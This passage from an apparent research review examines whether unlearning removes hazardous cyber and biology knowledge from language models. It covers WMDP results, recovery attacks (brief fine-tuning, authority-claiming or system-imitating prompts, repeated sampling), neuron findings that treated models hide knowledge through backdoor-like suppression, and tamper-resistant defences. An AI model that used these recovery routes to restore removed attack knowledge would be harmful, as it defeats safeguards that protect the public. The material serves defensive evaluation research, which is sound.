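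A public quiz on dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover neighbouring topics, earlier steps or single components. This assumes that a model that has lost this knowledge will also have lost much of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues tested the assumption with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. They report no such check for cybersecurity.

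For the cyber forget set, the researchers collected passages from the code-hosting site GitHub and had a language model pick out those with detailed offensive procedures. The retain set was Wikipedia text. They applied RMU to three open-weight models to remove biology and cyber knowledge together. MMLU, the measure of general ability in the results below, is a multiple-choice test across dozens of school and professional subjects, including computer security. Random guessing would score 25% in every column.

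| Model | WMDP-cyber, before → after | All of MMLU | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 65% → 45% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 84% → 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 80% → 58% |

This was much better than the alternatives at the time. LLMU, a method built on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr's cyber score only to 39.5%, while reducing its MMLU score to 44.7% and its conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.00.

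### Newer figures

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old and small by current standards. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models, testing all twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and running a smaller check on Qwen2.5-14B. Their forget set was biology text, so their results are evidence about the methods in general and can't replace the cyber results above.

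On Llama, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 28% with NPO and 27% with RMU, about as low as the test can measure. Accuracy on MMLU was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. On Qwen, the two methods had closer multiple-choice results, and the difference between them appeared when the model had to write text.

| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions, choosing a letter | 36% | 32% |
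| WMDP questions, written answers containing the right answer | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 14% | 45% |

After treatment with NPO, the Llama model could answer 72% of general-knowledge questions but none of a set of school mathematics problems, so it had lost something more basic than knowledge of biology. When Fan and colleagues asked it to write out an answer, it repeated one meaningless fragment. NPO had lowered its scores for all four answer letters together, so the wrong choice came from general damage rather than a targeted gap in its knowledge. RMU kept the scores closer to the original but changed their order.

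Fan and colleagues rank RMU as the best compromise overall, but the written answers also show that it leaves more of the target knowledge accessible than its quiz score suggests. An automatic judge found the right answer in 34% of the written responses from the Qwen model treated with RMU. Guessing can explain a score of 32% on a four-choice quiz, but not this many correct written answers. On Llama, the share fell from 70% before treatment to 16% with RMU, compared with 2% for NPO. Three different judges gave much the same pattern on Llama, though no human graders checked the answers.

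### What goes along with the attack knowledge

The right-hand column of the RMU results for cyber is the most worrying for anyone who wants a useful programming assistant. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, computer security scores fell by half for Zephyr, nearly two thirds for Yi and 40% for Mixtral. These losses barely affect the MMLU average because computer security is a small part of the test. Li and colleagues say that RMU removes too much, including introductory material.

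It would be surprising if it didn't, because ordinary computing knowledge overlaps with attack knowledge, as "pointer" and "shellcode" did in the invented layer. Explaining why a program crashes when it writes past the end of an array means explaining a classic way to attack it. System administrators scan their own networks for open services with the same tools that intruders use.

Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text. With similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose. They therefore used Wikipedia instead of the retain set they had compiled for cyber, which covered ordinary security and programming topics such as databases and operating systems. Wikipedia gave RMU little information about which security and programming knowledge to keep and which to remove.

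The damage didn't extend to every related subject. Scores in college computer science fell from 50% to 49% for Zephyr and from 63% to 57% for Yi, but rose from 64% to 67% for Mixtral. These are questions about computer science, and the paper reports no separate test of writing or repairing programs, so the effect on everyday coding is mostly unmeasured.

To handle the trade-off, Li and colleagues propose serving the treated model to the general public and the original to security professionals whose identity the company has verified. This is sensible for a company that does not release its weights, but the original model still has the attack skill, so the company has to guard it.

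### What a low score can mean

Part of the drop on WMDP-cyber is probably unrelated to the particular texts in the forget set. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched the 1,000 cyber documents that researchers use as a forget set for the knowledge behind the benchmark's questions. For 46% of the questions, some long word from the correct answer also appeared in the documents. But four of the first five matches they read were coincidences. For example, a question about where to place a guard value near a return address matched a document that mentioned the "address" of a network card.

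They estimate that a model could have learned roughly 10 to 15% of the quiz from the documents. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five questions, but it fits the result of their own method, which lowers the probability of only the less predictable words in the forget texts and reduced the cyber score by only about 3 to 5 points. They attribute RMU's much larger drop to disruption of the whole domain, including answers that a model could not have learned from the documents.

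In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, Hu and colleagues' method is closer to untraining, and RMU is closer to unlearning. Li and colleagues wanted RMU's effect to spread from a limited sample to the whole hazardous subject, but they can't tell from a quiz score whether it spread only to the hazardous part or to everything that resembles security.

Nor is 25% the right target. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 WMDP-cyber questions, which judged 20 of them harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. A model that started at 58% should go on answering those 20 about as well as before and guess at the other 108:

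(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

For Zephyr, which started at 44%, the same calculation gives 28%, almost exactly where RMU left it. This match doesn't show that RMU removed only harmful knowledge, because removing all of Zephyr's security knowledge would have given 25%, only three points lower. Zephyr also lost 20 points on MMLU computer security, which suggests that RMU removed a good deal of harmless knowledge too. A single average also doesn't show which topics a model has lost. For this reason, *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) proposes a separate cyber benchmark, UNCD-Cyber, that breaks the subject into individual concepts.

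A method can also lower a model's score without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that redirects a model's activations while it is running. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-cyber from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than one point, doing at least as well as RMU on both benchmarks. Because the weights were unchanged, anyone who switched off the redirection would regain access to whatever the model knew.

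### From a quiz to an attack

To carry out an attack, an attacker has to explore an unfamiliar system, guess where it is weak, and try something, then read the error message and try something else, perhaps dozens of times, while keeping track of what has already failed. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions with four answers each, which the model answers without tools, so its score doesn't measure whether a model can plan such a sequence or recover when a step goes wrong.

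Li and colleagues write that a high WMDP score doesn't make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine its knowledge. They think a low score is more informative, because a model without the knowledge probably can't help an attacker much. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2024, but it is weaker for an agent, a model that can run commands and read the results. One WMDP-cyber question asks what number a short C program will print after a series of arithmetic operations. An agent that can't work out the answer could run the program. It can also look up a tool's syntax in the manual or find it by trial and error. But an agent that can no longer interpret the results it reads may fail at the first step, so a modest loss of knowledge could hurt its performance more in a long attack than on a quiz. The score doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

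Developers who assess their models for cyber risk use practical tests as well as quizzes. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a collection of questions that test theoretical knowledge and 40 capture-the-flag challenges that test practical skill. In such a challenge, the model has to break into a practice target or solve a similar puzzle and return a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Newer evaluations are larger. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six of the strongest available models on 240 challenges from four public collections, including attacks on websites and compiled programs, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

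No published study seems to have applied unlearning to a model that could complete such challenges and then retested the model on them, though there may be one this report missed, and companies may have run the experiment privately. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) follows the usual practice. It compares gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and its own method, measuring forgetting by accuracy on WMDP-cyber and side effects by tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. So it is unknown whether any of these methods removes, or even suppresses, the practical skill to carry out an attack.

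The experiment needs a model that is already good at attacking. Researchers mostly develop unlearning methods on open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, many of them several years old, which may solve too few challenges for a drop to be visible. This is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since one try at each of the 240 challenges, at $3 per attempt, would cost at most $720 per model. A developer that has trained a strong attacking model for its own tests is in a better position to run the experiment than most academic groups.

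## Is the knowledge gone after unlearning?

Unlearning can lower a model's score on hazardous questions to the level of guessing, but nobody can tell from that score whether the weights still hold the answers. Researchers have tried to recover the answers by retraining the model a little, questioning it differently, or examining its intermediate computations. Most of these attempts succeed, though some would also appear to succeed on a model that had never known the answers.

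### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They made the model unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked it about the rest. They chose unrelated facts so that the retraining couldn't teach the model the answers to those questions. For example, knowing the year the *Titanic* sank doesn't help anyone guess when the World Health Organization began, so a model that starts answering "1948" again after retraining must have kept the date through unlearning.

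The test works only if unlearning affects all the facts in the forget set in much the same way. If unlearning has only given the model a general habit of getting dates wrong, retraining on a few true dates weakens that habit, and the model recovers the other dates too. If unlearning has erased the dates, retraining on a few of them doesn't bring back the rest.

Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They drew their pretraining facts from the dates, questions from MMLU, and a filtered version of WMDP. They compared gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU (which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text), and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They ran the unlearning on ordinary prose but tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so that learning to avoid one format wouldn't count as forgetting. They limited the strength of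 each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

RMU and gradient ascent lowered the quiz scores considerably, and the wrong-answer method lowered them less. After retraining, every method had a Recovery Rate of at least 88% on the pretraining facts. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly 80% of the original's points above guessing. Each score is based on 314 answers and could be off by five or six points, which is too little to change the conclusion.

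Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the dates until accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, but accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining. They also retrained the RMU-treated version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published alongside WMDP, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy.

Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that certainly had some. They taught a model invented birthdays while letting only the first half of its layers change. They then unlearned some of those birthdays while letting only the second half change, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. This was a fairly hard case, because the unlearning had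 to hide some people's birthdays and not others'. Deeb and Roger are unsure how well it represents hiding that arises naturally.

High recovery in this test is good evidence that the weights still held the facts, but low recovery is weaker evidence that the facts were gone. An unlearning method could in principle hide each fact in a different part of the model, so uncovering some of them would leave the rest hidden.

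### Facts that the model learned late

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they fine-tuned an ordinary model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. The Recovery Rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers.

No model can score above 100%, so a Recovery Rate below 35% means that the treated model answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. By this test, two rather crude methods brought the treated model close to one that was never taught them.

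Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, much like the "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found in their letter-counting models. This is encouraging for a developer with an attack-trained copy, because the copy also acquired its skill after pretraining. Judging by the birthday results, the developer would have a better chance of removing what the attack training added than what the model learned about hacking in pretraining.

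However, an invented birthday is unconnected to anything else the model knows, whereas a model that practises exploiting memory errors builds on years' worth of public writing about pointers, compilers and debuggers that it absorbed in pretraining. Unlearning might remove something quite specific, such as knowledge of one particular monitor's blind spots, and leave the copy about as good at finding flaws as the master copy was. This would meet the definition of removal, because the master copy never had the attack training, but the resulting model would not be harmless.

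The birthdays were learned through supervised fine-tuning, while attack training often uses reinforcement learning as well. The evidence also comes from a single set of facts, on which RMU failed. Relying on RMU without testing the copy in question would be risky for a developer.

The same doubt applies to NPO's success on TOFU, because the model also learned about TOFU's fictional authors after pretraining. For this reason, Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on knowledge acquired during pretraining.

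### How little retraining it takes

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned RMU-treated models on only ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material and recovered most of the lost capability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods of the time.

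Fine-tuning on public text only loosely related to the removed material can also restore the knowledge. Someone trying to recover it therefore doesn't need the original model or the full forget set, but does need open weights or a company that sells fine-tuning.

An objection to all such tests is that the training can teach the model new information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that the tester may then mistake what the model has just learned for something it had kept.

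This matters a lot when the model is retrained on related public text, since an article about network protocols may well answer a test question about them. It hardly matters with ten unrelated examples, which can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions. Deeb and Roger's retraining material resembled the test in format and subject, but they had chosen the facts to be independent. For the birthdays, they could confirm this with a model that had never seen them. Nobody has a comparable model that went through the same pretraining without the twentieth century's dates, so those results depend on the assumption that the facts are unrelated. That assumption seems safe for dates but is less certain for WMDP questions, even after filtering.

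Training on school mathematics also shouldn't teach a model about weapons or hacking. An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, used GSM8K math problems to fine-tune models that had each undergone one of six unlearning methods. WMDP scores rose for five of the six. For GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term, the MMLU score rose too. The extra training may have repaired general damage from that method, so GradDiff's higher WMDP score isn't good evidence of hidden knowledge.

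The same experiment showed that quiz scores exaggerate recovery. When the experimenters examined the responses, only 40 to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The others came with broken text or reasoning that contradicted the chosen answer. In one test, the NPO-treated model's responses were so degenerate that its higher score was hard to interpret as recovery.

Guessing accounts for some of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treated model gets 730 of 1,000 four-choice questions wrong and then, after further training, gets 400 of those 730 right. If it knew 290 of the answers and guessed the other 440, it would get about 110 more right by luck, so about 28% of the apparently recovered answers would be lucky guesses. In the LessWrong experiment, 53 to 60% of the recovered answers didn't look genuine, about twice that share, so luck of this kind probably isn't the whole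 explanation.

The recovered share (points regained compared with points lost) could therefore be much too high if it is measured only with a multiple-choice quiz. But the LessWrong result doesn't show that the unlearning methods removed the knowledge. When the extra training was in school mathematics, even a modest number of genuine answers had to come from knowledge already in the weights.

For a developer, the mathematics result may be more worrying than the deliberate attacks, because a company's own routine fine-tuning could bring back knowledge it had tried to remove. Unrelated training had a similar effect in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers.

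### Asking the question another way

Most people who use a commercial model can't train it, so they can only change their prompts. This is sometimes enough to recover knowledge after unlearning. Small, innocuous changes to a benchmark's questions can bring out answers that the model failed to give to the original wording.

Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst released a larger study in November 2026. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes tests that changed the questions and used strategic prompts. According to a Taiwanese news report on the study, *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), the researchers tried six unlearning methods on TOFU. Four, including NPO and RMU, changed the model's weights, and the other two changed only the prompt. The methods that changed the weights worked better when there was a lot to forget.

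Even so, adversarial prompts retrieved the target information from those models in 72.8 to 84.3% of attempts. The rate for a model with no unlearning was 87.5%, so unlearning reduced it by 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions worked best, succeeding 86.6% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions worked worst, at 45 to 70%. Research on hazardous knowledge usually measures forgetting with multiple-choice quizzes, so it may underestimate how much a model still knows.

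The Microsoft result also weakens the case that material learned late is easy to remove. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers seemed to remove the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study almost completely. But after unlearning with the methods in the Microsoft study, a clever prompt could still recover information about TOFU's fictional authors, which the model had also learned in fine-tuning. The method probably matters as well as when the model learned the material. RMU did badly in both studies.

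The Microsoft figures would also be easier to interpret with the success rate for a model that had never encountered the invented authors. A leading question may contain part of its answer, so a model could score by agreeing with it. The study also found that questions in seven languages other than English retrieved almost nothing, succeeding in 33 of 1,116 attempts. Unlearning may work better across languages, or a model fine-tuned on English text about invented people may have trouble discussing them in other languages, with or without unlearning. Testing the model in those languages before unlearning would show which explanation is right.

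*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that some methods withstand new prompts fairly well. It tested eight methods by asking the treated models rephrased biology questions from WMDP. It examined the models' answers, the scores they gave to each possible answer, and what linear probes could read from their activations. RMU held up, as did TAR, a method meant to resist recovery, but ELM did not. Since RMU failed every retraining test, prompts and probes probably miss something that retraining uncovers. Deeb and Roger had already noted that probes find little in RMU-treated models, although people have obtained hazardous answers from such models with handwritten prompts.

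### Asking many times

Researchers often test a treated model with greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most probable next token and so always gives the same answer to the same question. In everyday use, a model usually picks its next token at random, favoring more probable ones. *Leak@k* (2026) tested treated models with this kind of sampling on WMDP, TOFU and a third benchmark, MUSE. The supposedly forgotten information reliably resurfaced with almost all existing methods.

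The paper's measure, after which it is named, is how likely the information is to appear when the model produces k answers. If each answer had the same independent chance p of containing it, that would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that gives the right answer only 5% of the time will usually appear to have forgotten it if asked once. The probability of at least one right answer rises to 64% over 20 attempts and 92% over 50.

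Getting a correct answer within 50 attempts is weak evidence that a model has kept the knowledge if the questions are easy to guess. Someone guessing at random on a four-choice question would almost certainly pick the right letter at least once in 50 tries. The correct answer may also be of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 50 it is. But an attacker can test candidate exploits by running them and discard the failures. A model that rarely produces a working exploit after unlearning could therefore still be useful to a patient attacker, and a developer who tests it only once per task will underestimate the danger.

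Some extraction methods are too powerful to be informative. A soft token attack replaces words in the prompt with lists of numbers that correspond to no word, and adjusts the numbers until the model gives the desired answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such attacks can get any information out of a model, whichever unlearning method its developer used. The tester has to know the answer to adjust the numbers towards it, so the prompt in effect supplies the answer, and the model's output is no evidence that the model had it.

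A model can also reconstruct removed information from what it still knows. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, criticise existing methods for removing isolated facts while overlooking what the model can infer from related ones. A model might lose what it learned from every document describing a certain flaw, but still know how the affected program handles its input and could work out the flaw from that. Untraining, in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense, could still have succeeded perfectly.

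### Looking inside

Tests from outside can show that a treated model kept its knowledge, but they reveal little about how the treatment hid it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines individual neurons. A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, from the text so far. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The model's answer depends on the final total.

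Anthropic examined 23 publicly available models that other researchers had modified to forget material on cyberattacks. By the usual standard, the unlearning appeared to have worked. The models' scores on WMDP-cyber had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

Shone and Dunlap then scored the same questions in another way. Instead of having the model pick one of four letters, they removed the letters and compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each option. For example, on a hypothetical question about which flaw lets a visitor's input run as a database command, a treated model might pick the wrong letter but still give "SQL injection" a higher probability than any of the other three options. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most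 of the questions that the original model had got right.

The other nine models can't be assumed to have lost the knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work, reports results for two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT. Models treated with these methods ranked the right answer first only 32 to 47% of the time, so they were presumably among the nine. Unlearning had shifted their internal signals in one common direction whenever they read a cyber question. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the models ranked the right answer first 72 to 84% of the time. The shift resembles the common one that Palit and colleagues found in ordinary forgetting.

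### Disruption and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which unlearning hides knowledge. The methods with the best quiz scores disrupt the model's calculation when the text is about cybersecurity. Infobae reports that, after treatment, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to such text than before, but still respond weakly to everything else. This adds so much noise to the running total that the model can't complete its normal calculation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, which in this case is the subject of cybersecurity.

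RMU's loss function would be expected to produce something like this, since it rewards large, meaningless activations on hazardous text and normal ones elsewhere. This would also explain why RMU passes so many tests. Rephrasing a hazardous question doesn't change its subject, so it still triggers the noise. A linear probe reads activations that the noise has already obscured. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it may only need to reduce the activity of the noisy neurons for the original computation to work again. This would explain why fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples worked for Łucki and colleagues.

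Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) or TAR instead seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. 新智元 attributes this to a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text before unlearning. Unlearning increased their activations by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of several hundred with TAR. It therefore also damages how the models handle ordinary text, which fits the general damage that Fan and colleagues found after NPO.

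The most direct evidence comes from undoing some of the changes. In several treated models, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from making the model slightly more like the original.

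Those few dozen neurons were more plausibly blocking answers that the rest of the model had kept than storing the missing knowledge themselves. In the companion post on the same methods, deleting a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, so a few dozen could hardly store the answers to many different questions about cybersecurity.

This evidence also avoids the main objection to relearning tests, because it involves no further training. The argument that the experimenters put some knowledge back by using neurons from the original model is weak, because they used few neurons and compared them with random ones. Comparing the probabilities of the answers adds nothing to the model.

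### What the neuron results leave open

A model can rank the right answer first without knowing it, because the correct option in a quiz is sometimes the most natural phrase. A model that had never read about cyberattacks might rank many correct options first because it writes good technical English. Shone and Dunlap's count covers only the questions that the original model answered correctly, which probably include the ones that are easier to guess. A comparison with a model that was never taught the material would show how much of the result comes from natural phrasing. Natural phrasing couldn't explain why restoring a few dozen neurons brings answers back, or why the K-FADE and CUT models improve so much when one direction is removed.

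The quiz's requirements are also somewhat unfair, since Hu and colleagues estimate that a model couldn't have learned most of the answers from the usual forget set. Shone and Dunlap similarly argue, according to Infobae, that a technique that erased the information might not do well on today's tests. The known way to get a very low score is to disrupt anything that looks like cybersecurity, so the tests reward hiding knowledge over removing it.

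They doubt that a trained model can completely forget cyber knowledge that isn't in the forget set, and suggest separating hazardous material during training. This is discouraging for a developer who already has a finished model.

And the study didn't test whether any of the 23 models could help someone carry out an attack.

Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons whose roles were fixed in pretraining, which supports Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes. If attack training works the same way, it would largely connect abilities the model already had, such as reading machine code and spotting a missing check. It might be possible to undo those connections, but the abilities would remain, and a little more attack training could reconnect them.

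Neuron readings also helped identify what a model had been fine-tuned to do. 新智元 describes a blind test on 68 small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, 58 of which contained a hidden behaviour. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40% of cases when it could only read the model's output, 61% when it could also push the model further in the direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most, and 75% when it had the neuron readings too. The same model graded the results, using descriptions of each add-on's training. The hidden behaviours included false beliefs and secret words, so it is uncertain how well the tools would detect an attack skill.

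### Testing a treated copy for a leftover skill

None of the recovery tests measured the ability to carry out an attack, and Deeb and Roger's design doesn't extend easily to skills. But many of these studies needed a model that had never been taught the material, and a developer that has trained a copy of its model to attack can use the master copy for this.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the master copy solves 12 of 100 practical hacking challenges, the attack-trained copy solves 40, and unlearning brings the attack-trained copy down to 13. Judging by those scores alone, the skill seems to be gone. The developer then gives both the treated copy and the master copy the same short course in ordinary programming, with no attack material. If the master copy now solves 14 challenges and the treated copy solves 33, the treated copy still had most of the skill after unlearning. The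 programming course can't have taught it, or the master copy would have improved about as much.

This comparison answers the objection that a relearning test teaches new material. It also avoids the problem with multiple-choice quizzes, since a model can't guess the flag in a hacking challenge by luck or earn a point with broken text. The developer would have to allow several attempts at each challenge, because *Leak@k* found that models can still give the forgotten answer on rare occasions.

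If both copies ended up at 14, the developer would have reason for some confidence, but not certainty. Different training might still bring the skill back, as Deeb and Roger concede for their own test, and each further check takes more time and computing power. All this work would also produce a model that is, at best, about as weak at attacks as the master copy the developer already had.

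## Can unlearning be made hard to reverse?

Ordinary unlearning trains a model to do badly on hazardous material but doesn't train it to resist later fine-tuning. Since 2024, researchers have tried to fix this by simulating that fine-tuning during training, by leaving alone the parts of the model's computation that harmless knowledge also depends on, or by training new weights to imitate the unlearned model. Outside researchers have examined the first approach most closely, and its leading example failed their tests.

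### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) in 2024. It starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values, much as RMU does. It then simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on hazardous material, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would recover less hazardous knowledge. They tested the resulting model against 28 attacks and claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

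Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested a published TAR model, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to forget hazardous biology. They used the original code to run three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the quiz score back to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs. But for every attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again with a different seed.

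Averaging the original results also hid a weakness. Most of the 28 attacks were variations on one kind of fine-tuning, and Tamirisa and colleagues had found that the two attacks of another kind succeeded. In a hypothetical case where 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two restore it to 60%, the average is 27.5%, which looks like a successful defence.

Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, so that the attacker's training damages the model. When training stayed stable, most of the score came back. It also came back after fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten material, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

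TAR's developers responded by asking for a test of their newer version, the one that failed the repeated attacks. The earlier version also had a different problem: it scored around 25% in the standard quiz format but over 45% when the question came in the model's usual chat format and a person or another model read the whole answer. The newer version fixed this but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

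A related defence, RepNoise, was meant to keep a small chat model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. The original test always presented the examples in the same order. When the order was shuffled, some runs made the model as harmful as one with no defence, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also undid much of the protection. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR, which was designed for language models, did not make unlearning in image classifiers harder to reverse.

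These failures count against TAR and RepNoise more than against rehearsal in general. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest that rehearsal might help because ordinary unlearning may switch off the parts of a model that produce a skill without erasing them. Training changes weights according to how they contributed to the output, so it can't target parts that are switched off. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set reactivates those parts, so MUDMAN computes each unlearning update on such a copy and applies it to the original.

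MUDMAN also checks each weight separately and changes it only if the change would improve the model's predictions on ordinary text. Suppose the unlearning gradient for three weights is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient for ordinary text is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The signs disagree on the second weight, so the update uses (0.4, 0, 0.1). This filter accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR.

That advantage was 40%, but it was measured against an adapted version of TAR that lacked its first stage, and on models of only 14 million to 1 billion parameters. One task was to remove the ability to write Python, which is closer to an attack skill than most of what researchers try to unlearn. But Sondej and colleagues measured how well the model predicted Python code, not whether it could write a working program. The other task was to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They chose MUDMAN's settings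 through hundreds of trials that all ended with the same relearning procedure, so it may resist that procedure better than others. The relearning also used text on the same subject as the forget set, which could have taught the model some of the material afresh. They suggest Deeb and Roger's test, which uses independent facts, as a next step.

A model can also pass a relearning test because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, argue that earlier rehearsal methods can't rule this out, because they check general ability only before the simulated fine-tuning. Their method, update-matched unlearning, records the weight change Δ from a simulated attack and minimises

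L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ · D(θ₀ + Δ, θ + Δ).

Here θ is the model being defended, θ₀ is the same model before the defence, and D measures how much their predictions differ on the retain set. Both models receive the update Δ, so the defence isn't penalised for ordinary things they both learn from it. If only the defended model received Δ, training would push it to undo useful learning as well.

A 3-billion-parameter model had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors through gradient ascent with a retain term. Retraining it on a tenth of the forget set brought back 45% of the wording of the other answers. With the new method, the figure was 25%, compared with about 19% before retraining. The defended model also learned to classify news stories slightly better, reaching 85% accuracy against 82% without the defence. When the reference model didn't receive the update, accuracy was 79%.

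When the starting point was RMU instead, retraining still brought back 52% of the wording, down from 88%. Most of the evidence concerns facts about invented and real people. Li, Tao and colleagues also report less recovery on WMDP, but they report no results on practical attack tasks.

### Sparing what harmless knowledge uses

MUDMAN's filter drops individual weights from an update. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that this is too fine-grained because the damage follows broader patterns. When they made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the update also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as the target fact. The model can become less likely to answer "Paris" because its general concept of a capital has been damaged. Training on any other text about capitals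 then repairs that concept and restores the answer "Paris".

Sondej and Yang found that unlearning usually became reversible once it raised the model's loss on ordinary text by even 0.1%, while unlearning below that threshold tended to last. Deeb and Roger had allowed far more disruption than this, which would explain why retraining on independent facts works so well.

CIR removes the shared part of the model's internal signals before it calculates an update. For an activation a, it first subtracts the part that lies along the average activation m,

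a′ = a − (a · m̂) m̂, where m̂ = m/‖m‖,

and then does the same for the directions in which activations vary most, known as principal components. It treats the gradients in the same way.

The invented two-activation layer from the account of RMU shows the effect. "Shellcode" was at (1, 0) and "pointer" at (0.8, 0.6), so an update meant for "shellcode" dragged "pointer" along with 80% of the force. Suppose the shared direction is that of "pointer". Subtracting it from "shellcode" leaves

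(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48),

which has no overlap with "pointer". An update based on this remainder leaves "pointer" where it was, though it moves "shellcode" only 36% as far. With two dimensions the side effect has to go somewhere, and here it lands on "pastry". A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so there is more room to avoid harmless concepts.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with a filtered set of 203 WMDP-cyber questions and 144 on biology. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and tested it on the rest. They report that, after this attack, CIR had reduced accuracy 30 times as much as the best alternative on cyber and 80 times as much on biology, while disrupting the model far less.

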